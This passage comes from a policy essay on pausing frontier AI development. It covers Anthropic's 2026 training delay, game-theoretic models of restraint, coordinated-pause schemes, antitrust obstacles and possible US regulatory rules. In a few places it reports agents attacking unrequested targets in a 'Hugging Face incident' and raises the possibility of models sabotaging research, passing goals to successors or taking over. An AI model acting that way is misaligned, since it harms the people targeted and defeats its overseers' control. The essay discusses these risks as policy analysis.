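Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some of their unreleased models were better than anything on the market at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises those interviews, adds that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities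 that maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its library said they had verified the proof. If companies keep their strongest systems private, Google could top the public index while another developer has better models, and a halt in internal development could change who leads without affecting the index.

### Revenue and investors

OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue before either company's summer halt. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from 5.7 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from 9.3 billion to 12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded 11.5 billion. Shareholders were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth when it announced its first halt, so later comparisons between the two companies can't by themselves show what the pauses cost.

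Also in the second quarter, Anthropic moved engineers to security and suspended most new product features. Its revenue still grew, reaching an annual rate above 65 billion dollars by the end of July. This is modest evidence that a company can divert staff to safety for a few months without losing its commercial position. But Anthropic was selling models it had already trained, so its growth is little evidence of how a long halt in training would affect a company.

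Investors didn't seem to mind the November delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising a record 81 billion dollars. A single day's trading has many possible causes, and the price was already swinging widely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company's value had reached 2 trillion dollars on its first day of trading and then settled at around 1.3 trillion. The rise at least counts against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down, though they might react very differently to a year-long stop.

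Safeguards also have a running cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it watches. A competitor that skipped such monitoring would have more computing capacity left for research after both companies resumed.

### Whether the others slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some reinforcement learning in August, so neither was strictly stopping alone, though neither had made its halt conditional on the other's. When two leading developers lose similar amounts of time, the gap between them hardly changes, but both lose ground to anyone who continues. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. Nothing in that record suggests it slowed down because its rivals had, which fits Gan's finding that competitors keep most of their speed when one developer stops. It fits just as well with Google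 following a schedule it had set long before.

Anthropic's November delay is the closest any developer has come so far to stopping on its own. Amodei says no incident forced it. It affects pre-training, the most expensive stage of building a model, and went beyond what the company's pause policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the delay as a first voluntary step towards rules he wants Congress to impose on everyone, and he still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

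Anthropic is using the time to move staff from improving its models to safety and security. Dozens of engineers had moved by the end of November and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one. This rule could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay itself, since it adds up to two weeks each time a new model joins the research. But Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for part of the lost time.

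At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a six-week delay loses roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025. A rival improving at the old pace would need about twelve weeks to make the progress Anthropic could have made in six.

Some observers doubt that the companies gave up much. Online critics quoted by Liu suspected that "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell a real safety pause from an excuse. A LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose the company if it were secretly racing. Neither commenter had evidence about Anthropic's training schedule. The staff transfers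 and the waiting period are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

OpenAI responded to the delay within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence should be allowed to exceed human ability. Such limits would apply to future systems and would not change current training.

How much ground Anthropic loses depends on whether it ends the delay in January as planned. Amodei has said the company will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by then. If Anthropic is two or three months ahead of its nearest rival, the six-week delay uses up part of that lead. If it is roughly level with OpenAI, as the public rankings suggest, it is already falling behind, and each extra week would bring it closer to dropping out.

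## Whether restraint can hold without enforcement

No law or contract obliges Anthropic's rivals to match the delay it announced in November 2026, so they will slow down only if they think it serves their interests. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when slowing down would do so. Much depends on how dangerous each developer thinks the technology is and how soon it would notice a rival speeding up.

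### When slowing is the best reply to slowing

Axios described the AI companies as caught in "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet. If AI development worked like this, a developer would keep racing even if it were certain its rival would slow down.

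Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example of two countries, the extinction risk is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if the rival does. He then supposes that the risk is 10 percent if neither rushes, and that the resulting world would be somewhere between one your country leads and one the rival leads. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may be too much to accept for the sake of leading the world.

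The example in the table scores extinction as 0 and a surviving world led by one's own country as 100. It assumes that mutual restraint leads to an outcome halfway between the two countries' preferred worlds, and that each country has an even chance of finishing first if both rush.

| Value of a surviving world led by the rival | Both slow | You rush, rival slows | You slow, rival rushes | Both rush | Chance of the rival slowing above which you should slow |
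|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 25 | No chance is high enough |
| 25 | 56 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 76% |
| 50 | 68 | 50 | 20 | 35 | 46% |
| 75 | 79 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 26% |

If a country thinks a rival-led world is as bad as extinction, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it values that world at more than about 11, its best reply to a rival that slows is to slow too, though its best reply to one that rushes is still to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to chase a hare if he doubts the others will stay.

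In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing is better whatever the rival does, but in a stag hunt the best choice depends on whether a country trusts its rival to slow down. In a stag hunt, a country that values a rival-led world at 50 should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same. Carlsmith points out that predictions can therefore be self-fulfilling, because two countries that each expect the other to rush both have good reason to rush. If each project adds its own danger, slowing down may be the best choice even when the rival rushes, and restraint then doesn't require trust.

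A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, shows how a stag hunt can fail. It asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to the companies' lack of confidence that the others would follow. Amodei has since given another reason, that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach safety researchers much.

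The example also assumes that both countries believe the risk figures. Suppose a government values a rival-led world at 50 but thinks each risk is a fifth as large, at 10, 12 and 2 percent. If its rival slows, it scores 90 by rushing and 73.5 by slowing. It also does better by rushing if its rival rushes, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. It would welcome an enforceable treaty, because mutual restraint scores 73.5 and a mutual race only 67, but it would break an unenforced one.

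A government that sees no risk scores 75 whether both sides race or both slow, so a treaty would gain it nothing, and any losses from the delay would leave it worse off. Carlsmith considers this worse than either game, because such a player will rush whatever the others do and doesn't want a general slowdown either. Evidence of the danger might change its mind, but assurances about the rival would not.

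### Two firms and a safety threshold

Carlsmith's countries each make a single choice, but real developers watch one another and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0, a pause, to 1, racing at full speed. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so a firm that pauses keeps its capability and can start again at any time.

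A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster is either constant or rises with the frontier's distance above the threshold. If the firms pause above the threshold, some danger remains until the threshold catches up, because the systems that created the danger still exist.

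Each firm earns profit at the rate

e^(a × its own capability − b × its rival's capability)

where a is larger than b, so both earn more if both advance equally. If both race forever, disaster is only a matter of time, because the frontier keeps moving away from the threshold. They may do it anyway, since they value early profits more than late ones and count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to the public would find restraint easier.

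In this model, pacing means advancing at exactly the threshold's speed. A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that paces. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (a − b) than if both pace, and the gain is worth having if the hazard is smaller than that amount. If a rival races regardless, a leader that paces gives up (1 − g) × a in growth, which is more because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. These two quantities are the cutoffs between the model's three regions.

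Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the actual rate does. In one of their examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard in the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
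| Above 1 | Pacing, because a leader gains by slowing even against a rival that always races |

The middle region is a stag hunt. Both firms would rather pace, but each should race if the other is going to.

### The leader that waits

In the strategy that supports pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses until either the follower catches up or the threshold moves up to the leader's position. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, they advance together as it moves.

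In the example, the leader starts at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, while its rival is at 0.10, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.345 in units of its initial rate of profit. If it paces until the rival draws level, they are worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing and, by the model's formulas, 0.370 if the rival then paces too. Pacing therefore lowers the leader's profits by about 1.5 percent in the first case and raises them by about 7 percent in the second, so it increases expected profits if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to pace too.

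These numbers are invented, and a real leader couldn't estimate them so precisely, but they suggest that a short slowdown can test a rival's intentions at little loss to the leader. The loss grows as the leader moves farther above the threshold, because waiting then means a longer loss of growth and continued exposure to disaster. If safety is far enough behind, the leader never stops. Restraint that depends on the firms' own interests may therefore have to begin early, before the gap between capability and safety becomes too wide.

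Pacing is easier to sustain when the hazard is higher, the firms are more patient or safety research moves faster. Faster safety research helps because a pacing firm can then advance faster, so the firm gives up less by not racing. But in the version where the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research advances at almost the top speed of development.

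The threat of a race can replace an enforcer. Both firms hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is not too high, this works exactly when holding back together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together. Racing as punishment brings back the danger the firms were trying to avoid, so the threat is credible only because each firm would rather race than slow down alone once the other is racing.

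### What rivals can't see

All of this assumes that each firm knows what the other has built. Companies use their best models internally for months before release, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the capability, and it doesn't affect profits or danger. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival reacts. The rival can then race too, but it can't eliminate that lead.

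Pacing cannot hold in the racing-only region, however short the delay, and it holds at any delay when the hazard is high enough. Between these cases, it holds only up to a maximum delay. With the example's numbers, that maximum is about 0.61 units of time if the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9, and about 0.09 if it is constant at 0.6. Firms that think the technology is less dangerous therefore need to know more about each other's unreleased work for pacing to hold.

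Outside evaluators who work inside each company and track its internal models could shorten or remove the delay, which is how Fudenberg and Koh interpret METR's role. For this to help, the evaluators must share some of what they learn with rivals. If they report only to the company that hosts them, they may make that company safer without making its rivals more willing to slow down.

### Pauses that end and pauses that don't

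In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses but can resume at any time loses its lead without being overtaken. The follower catches up and then has no reason to go past, because that would bring back the danger and the overtaken firm would start racing again. In Gan's model, when one of three equal developers shows the same kind of caution, it falls 49 months behind and its rivals get almost all the chances of winning. This is because it commits to a slow speed permanently, so its rivals don't have to worry that it will speed up again.

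This is close to the difference between burning a lead and dropping out. Anthropic's delay, which is planned to end in January, resembles the pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that sold its chips and dismissed its training staff would be closer to Gan's permanent commitment. A developer that wants its restraint to spread power rather than hand it over should keep the means to restart and make sure rivals know it has them.

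The models also differ in what developers can win. Gan's developers compete for a prize at a finishing line, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's race has no end and a lead earns extra profit only while it lasts. If the first firm to reach some level of capability gained a decisive advantage, a follower that had just drawn level would be more tempted to press on, and its rival might get no chance to respond. The reassuring result therefore fits commercial competition better than a race for permanent dominance. It also depends on having only two firms, since a third that refused to wait would take the lead from both.

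### Four ways to coordinate a pause

Developers who can't rely on each other's self-interest can make promises. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023) sets out four versions of a scheme in which a failed safety test at one developer leads the others to pause. In each version, developers stop training the model that failed and similar ones, hold back their release, restrict access to any already on sale, and stop publishing related research. The versions differ in who checks the developers and who lets them restart. The last column follows Felstead's legal analysis.

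| Version | Who checks and enforces | Who decides that work can resume | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor that every developer hires | The auditor | Lower than for a joint contract, but real |
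| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Largely removed by the law that requires the pause |

Alaga and Schuett would rather have developers pause under a contract, a mutual auditor or the law than voluntarily, though they think voluntary pausing would be the easiest to start with. They regard the mutual auditor as the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, and want the law to require pauses eventually. One weakness of contracts is that courts in many countries will make a company that breaks one pay damages but rarely force it to do what it promised. A developer close to a very profitable breakthrough might pay the damages and carry on. Penalties tied to revenue would make that more expensive, and cloud companies could write the pause into their terms and cut off computing power to developers that ignored it.

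Any scheme of this kind gives developers a reason to misuse it. A leader could fail a test on purpose to hold back the competitors just behind it, and a developer far behind could trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that faking a failure would take several teams and somebody would probably talk. They also worry that a developer could cheat in the opposite direction by training its model to pass the tests.

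Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies, fearing the Communist Party's reaction, had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason looks weak three years later, when Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The pair's other reasons, that pauses would be short and that export controls limit China's supply of chips, are still somewhat persuasive.

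### What the companies have promised

None of the public initiatives of 2026 amounts to an agreement to pause. The petition "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, had 1,386 signatures by September. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

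*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes most of the cautiously worded letter. The signatories wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They wanted the US government to help build those tools but did not ask anyone to slow down now. They signed as individuals, so the letter binds no company. It is still useful in a stag hunt, because each company can learn from it that many people at its rivals share its worries.

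On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wanted the laboratories to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. Their request is not a law, however, and by Felstead's reasoning it would not protect the companies if a court found the framework to be an illegal agreement.

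Eight days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both finished models and how they are trained. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in order, and by "pacing" he does not mean halting training.

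Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly aligned, might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

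Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which Amodei called the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The step fits Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of hidden capabilities well, but it does not limit anyone's speed. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination on limits were "legally challenging" and would need help from governments.

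Musk endorsed the plan, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. That would undermine mutual trust, because every company would have a growing stock of models its rivals couldn't see. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Two governments with these views would be unlikely to wait for each other.

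Amodei argues that good practice can spread without any agreement, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He says the same can happen with customers and the press. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

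Events in autumn 2026 partly support his theory. OpenAI copied the promise of embedded evaluators within days. When Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run, OpenAI responded by proposing limits on future systems but did not delay its own run. Competition for staff and reputation seems able to spread measures that demand little of a company, but there is no sign yet that it can get companies to slow down.

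The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended some of these measures to six companies on 29 September. "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A company could meet all these terms without slowing its AI development. In Alaga and Schuett's classification, the accord is closest to voluntary pausing with better inspection, except that nobody has agreed which inspection results would lead to a pause.

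### Why antitrust law favours the lone pause

Developers who want to promise more than this face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead warns that a pause arranged between rival developers could look like an agreement to limit output, because each would be promising the others to hold back its products.

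A company that pauses alone takes little legal risk because it makes no agreement, while a joint contract with penalties carries the most risk. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, but Felstead points out that a failed test at one company would still cut another's output. The features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove an agreement.

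Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from them. But the developers' lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages at three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

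European law has a similar prohibition in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce the antitrust risk by making their commitments independently, without discussing them, and by letting an auditor pass on news of a failed test. They don't claim to be antitrust specialists. Felstead, who is one, is more doubtful about the auditor.

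The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no contract, because each firm only responds to what it sees the other doing. By Felstead's reasoning, such conduct should be closer to a lone pause than to a cartel, although a court might infer an agreement from how the companies communicated. Publishing information about their internal models would help firms sustain this kind of restraint, with less legal risk than promising competitors to act on that information. The restraint works only where the danger is large enough for both firms to prefer pacing, and it leaves them free to change their minds.

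Felstead would prefer a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say when they would assess a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because the industry is already concentrated. He wants a narrow one, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion.

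### Whether agreements protect the incumbents

The companies calling for restraint are mostly the leading ones, which makes people suspicious. Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with heavy rules and that Anthropic would escape much of its competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

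Fixed costs are the strongest part of this argument. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, the cost is 200 million dollars a year, or about 0.3 percent of the annual revenue rate Anthropic had reached by July. A company with a hundredth of that revenue would spend 31 percent of its revenue on the same service. A smaller company would probably need fewer evaluators, but its costs are unlikely to fall in proportion to its revenue.

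The same article questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR, which reports taking no money from AI companies, has received funds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. This connection doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, but it could make rivals hesitate to accept METR as the auditor that decides when they may resume work. An auditor's usefulness in a mutual pause depends on that acceptance.

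One reply is that the rules need to apply only to the frontier. Alaga and Schuett limit their scheme to models near or above the capability of the best existing ones, and consider it valuable for developers to publish smaller models openly. A new company would then pay for testing only when it was already spending far more on training. A pause of this kind also gives companies that are behind time to catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if companies that catch up must then stop as well, the pause protects the leaders from being overtaken. Alaga and Schuett would also forbid participating developers to release frontier models for anyone to download, and open models are the rivals that critics most want to protect.

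Fudenberg and Koh's formulas allow a rough test of whether restraint is a disguised cartel. In their example, pacing from a tie at the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345, so both firms gain from joint restraint. But if there were no danger, racing would be worth 0.50. The whole gain therefore comes from avoiding disaster, and firms that privately thought there was no danger would lose by slowing down together.

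The result depends partly on the model's assumptions that development costs nothing, firms don't set prices and no new competitor can enter. Real developers spend most of their computing budget on things other than serving customers, so an agreement to do less research could save each of them a great deal of money. Companies might therefore slow down for the reasons a cartel would, as well as for safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive led them to agree. An agreement that also restricted prices, sales of existing models or entry by newcomers would suggest a cartel's motives, since none of those restrictions is needed to keep capability from outpacing safety.

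The promises made so far do little for incumbents. The Accord and the embedded evaluators limit only the companies that accepted them, and an unenforced agreement can't keep a new developer out of the market. Covering only willing companies is also their main weakness as restraint, because the developers most likely to refuse are those that think the danger is small. Amodei argues that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective form of pacing, since it would cover the unwilling. But a law could also exclude competitors, which a voluntary promise cannot do, so the critics' charge applies more strongly to the rules he wants than to the promises he has obtained.

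Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's description of a race to the bottom and agrees that regulation can change what companies find profitable, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed terms for slowing that race. On this view, restraint is less likely to entrench the leading companies if people with no stake in them decide who must slow down, by how much and when the limit ends.

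## Enforcement by a national government

A national government can make every developer on its territory slow down, including those that would refuse a voluntary agreement. Critics fear that it would end up choosing which companies succeed. Carlsmith thinks it can avoid this as long as the regulator builds no AI itself and lets companies keep competing and keep their secrets. How well this works depends on which agency regulates and what kind of rule it enforces.

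### A regulator that builds nothing

Besides the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Carlsmith cites the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates food and drugs without making them. Many companies still make aircraft, food and drugs, even though they must keep experimenting to develop new products. He is partly answering the policy writer Dean Ball, whom he reads as arguing that people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe, so restraint must lead to centralised development. Carlsmith also expects that a determined government would enforce limits at home fairly well, even on algorithmic research, since governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons. He concedes that people would be more tempted to break an AI law than those bans.

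The comparison with the FAA fits an agency whose only job is certification, because the FAA gains nothing by grounding an aircraft. An intelligence agency isn't neutral, even though it builds no models. When it examines a model that can find security flaws, it gains a hacking tool and has a reason to keep that tool from others.

An aircraft that fails certification stays on the ground, but an AI model that is refused release can still work inside the company and help design its successor. A regulator that controls only releases could therefore widen the gap between what a company's leaders can use and what everyone else can. Carlsmith's proposal avoids this by requiring approval before each dangerous step in development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a regulator modelled on the FAA whose main power is to block or reverse a model's release. Outside testers would examine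 large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. However, blocking a release would not by itself stop a company from using the model for such research internally.

Companies can keep their secrets under Carlsmith's scheme if the regulator's staff don't leak what they read in safety cases. Leaks are easier to prevent within one country than between rival states, because one government can vet the staff and prosecute anyone who leaks. Some proposals for slowing development, however, deliberately give up some of this secrecy, because they depend on making companies publish part of their work.

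### Four rules for slowing American developers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 as a set of tentative ideas, describes four rules that the US government could impose, ordered from the simplest to administer to the hardest. It suggests starting with a pause, then moving to either minimum shares of computing power or a lag on research models, and adopting a cap on assessed risk once somebody can measure risk competently.

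A temporary pause would stop companies from improving any frontier model, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring them to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Officials would have little to interpret, so they would mainly decide when the pause begins and ends. Companies could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and might stockpile training data for later. The gaps between American companies would barely change. The American lead over China would shrink, though perhaps more slowly than its size suggests. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China came close, the American government could lift the pause.

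A rule setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would let companies resume some development. In one example, at least 70 percent of a company's computing power would serve outside customers and 25 percent would go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models stronger. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the rule relies on companies publishing their results. A company that used its safety chips to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated training data or train on their customers' data, since they could otherwise use sales to improve their models.

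Auditors inside each company would check the shares and decide which code the company could keep secret. Officials would adjust the percentages as they measured how fast models were improving. This gives auditors and officials more discretion than a pause does, but a company could point to a published number if they treated it unfairly.

Limiting every company to the same percentage of its computing power for capability research does not shorten the leader's lead. Suppose two companies enter Gan's takeoff period together, one with twice the other's chips. By Gan's formula for finishing dates, the larger finishes about four months ahead if both spend half their computing power on capability research, and about five months ahead if a rule cuts both to 7.7 percent. Published safety research could offset part of this advantage by giving the smaller company results it could not produce itself.

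A lag on research models would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The lag would slow companies most when progress is fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development would expect the rule to be a small burden, and might accept it for that reason. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. Under it, companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own laboratories.

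The leader would stay ahead under this rule, because its older models would still be better than its rivals' older ones, but its lead would compound more slowly. Auditors would need to judge which uses of a model count as AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post doubted that anyone could say exactly when training ends. Another objection was that untested capabilities would build up while companies waited.

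The cap on assessed risk limits danger directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company to exceed a limit such as 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. The FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour of flight. The 1 percent limit is so high because the AI Futures Project worked back from the total risk that the United States might reach by acting alone while staying ahead of China, which is about 40 percent in its example. It warns that companies might find even this limit extremely hard to meet because their systems would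 be changing so fast.

A risk cap rewards care in ways that a speed limit can't. A company that catches a model misbehaving has a reason to withdraw it, pay for better monitoring or switch to a safer design, and a company with strong evidence of safety may go faster. The leading company would often have to slow down first, because its models would be the most capable and probably the most dangerous, and a rival with better safeguards could overtake it.

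It also gives officials and assessors the most discretion. The AI Futures Project warns that this approach is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" than the others. A government that disliked one company could pressure the assessors, and nobody could prove that their estimate was biased. A rule about computing power applies to every frontier company, so officials can't easily write it to punish one of them. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators would have a better chance of proving it.

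### Limiting danger or limiting delay

A government that slows its own developers would like to promise that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay won't let a rival overtake them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether it can keep both promises. The paper represents the first as a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and the second as a deadline, which limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive. Gan reuses the 18-month takeoff from his model of racing developers and again allows a delay of 12 months.

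The answer depends on how much safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, the last model before the end of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the danger nearly six times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months at Gan's best guess of how productive the research is. If *a* is its true productivity as a fraction of that guess, development must last at least

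17.2 ÷ *a* months.

The deadline allows 30 months, so *a* has to be at least 0.57. If safety research is only half as productive as he guesses, no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

Gan also describes a policy that does keep them if *a* is at least 0.69. A company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path, 12 months late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. If *a* is between 0.57 and 0.69, he can't say whether any policy would work.

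Under this policy, the company serves no customers for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of 13 percent of the value of its services over five years, but for most companies the immediate problem would be surviving without sales. Google could draw on its other businesses, while a company that sells little besides AI would need investors willing to wait. Even if every company obeyed the rule, the firms with the richest parent companies could end up dominating the industry. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as in Gan's best guess, a gentler version would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent over five years, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

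Rules that fix how companies divide their computing power determine how long development takes but leave the danger uncertain, whereas a ceiling does the reverse. In the table, each rule delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan guesses. The last column comes from ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, with each rule adjusted to each set.

| Rule | Delay if safety research is half as productive | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
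|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 12 months | 15 to 71 lower |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | 12 months | 21 to 68 lower |
| Lag of 21 months on research models | 12 months | From 12 higher to 36 lower |
| Ceiling on risk | 25 months | From 24 higher to 74 lower |

The ceiling and the lag can increase the danger because they slow companies mostly near the end, when their models are already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, even minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, since companies would spend longer running risky systems without learning how to control them.

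These results come from one set of borrowed figures, in a model that assumes companies obey and represents the foreign rival only as a time limit. They still show a difficulty in moving from simple rules to a risk cap. The cap protects the public best when assessors can measure how much safety research achieves. Until they can, it gives them wide discretion over companies without guaranteeing either safety or a limited delay.

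### Selective licensing

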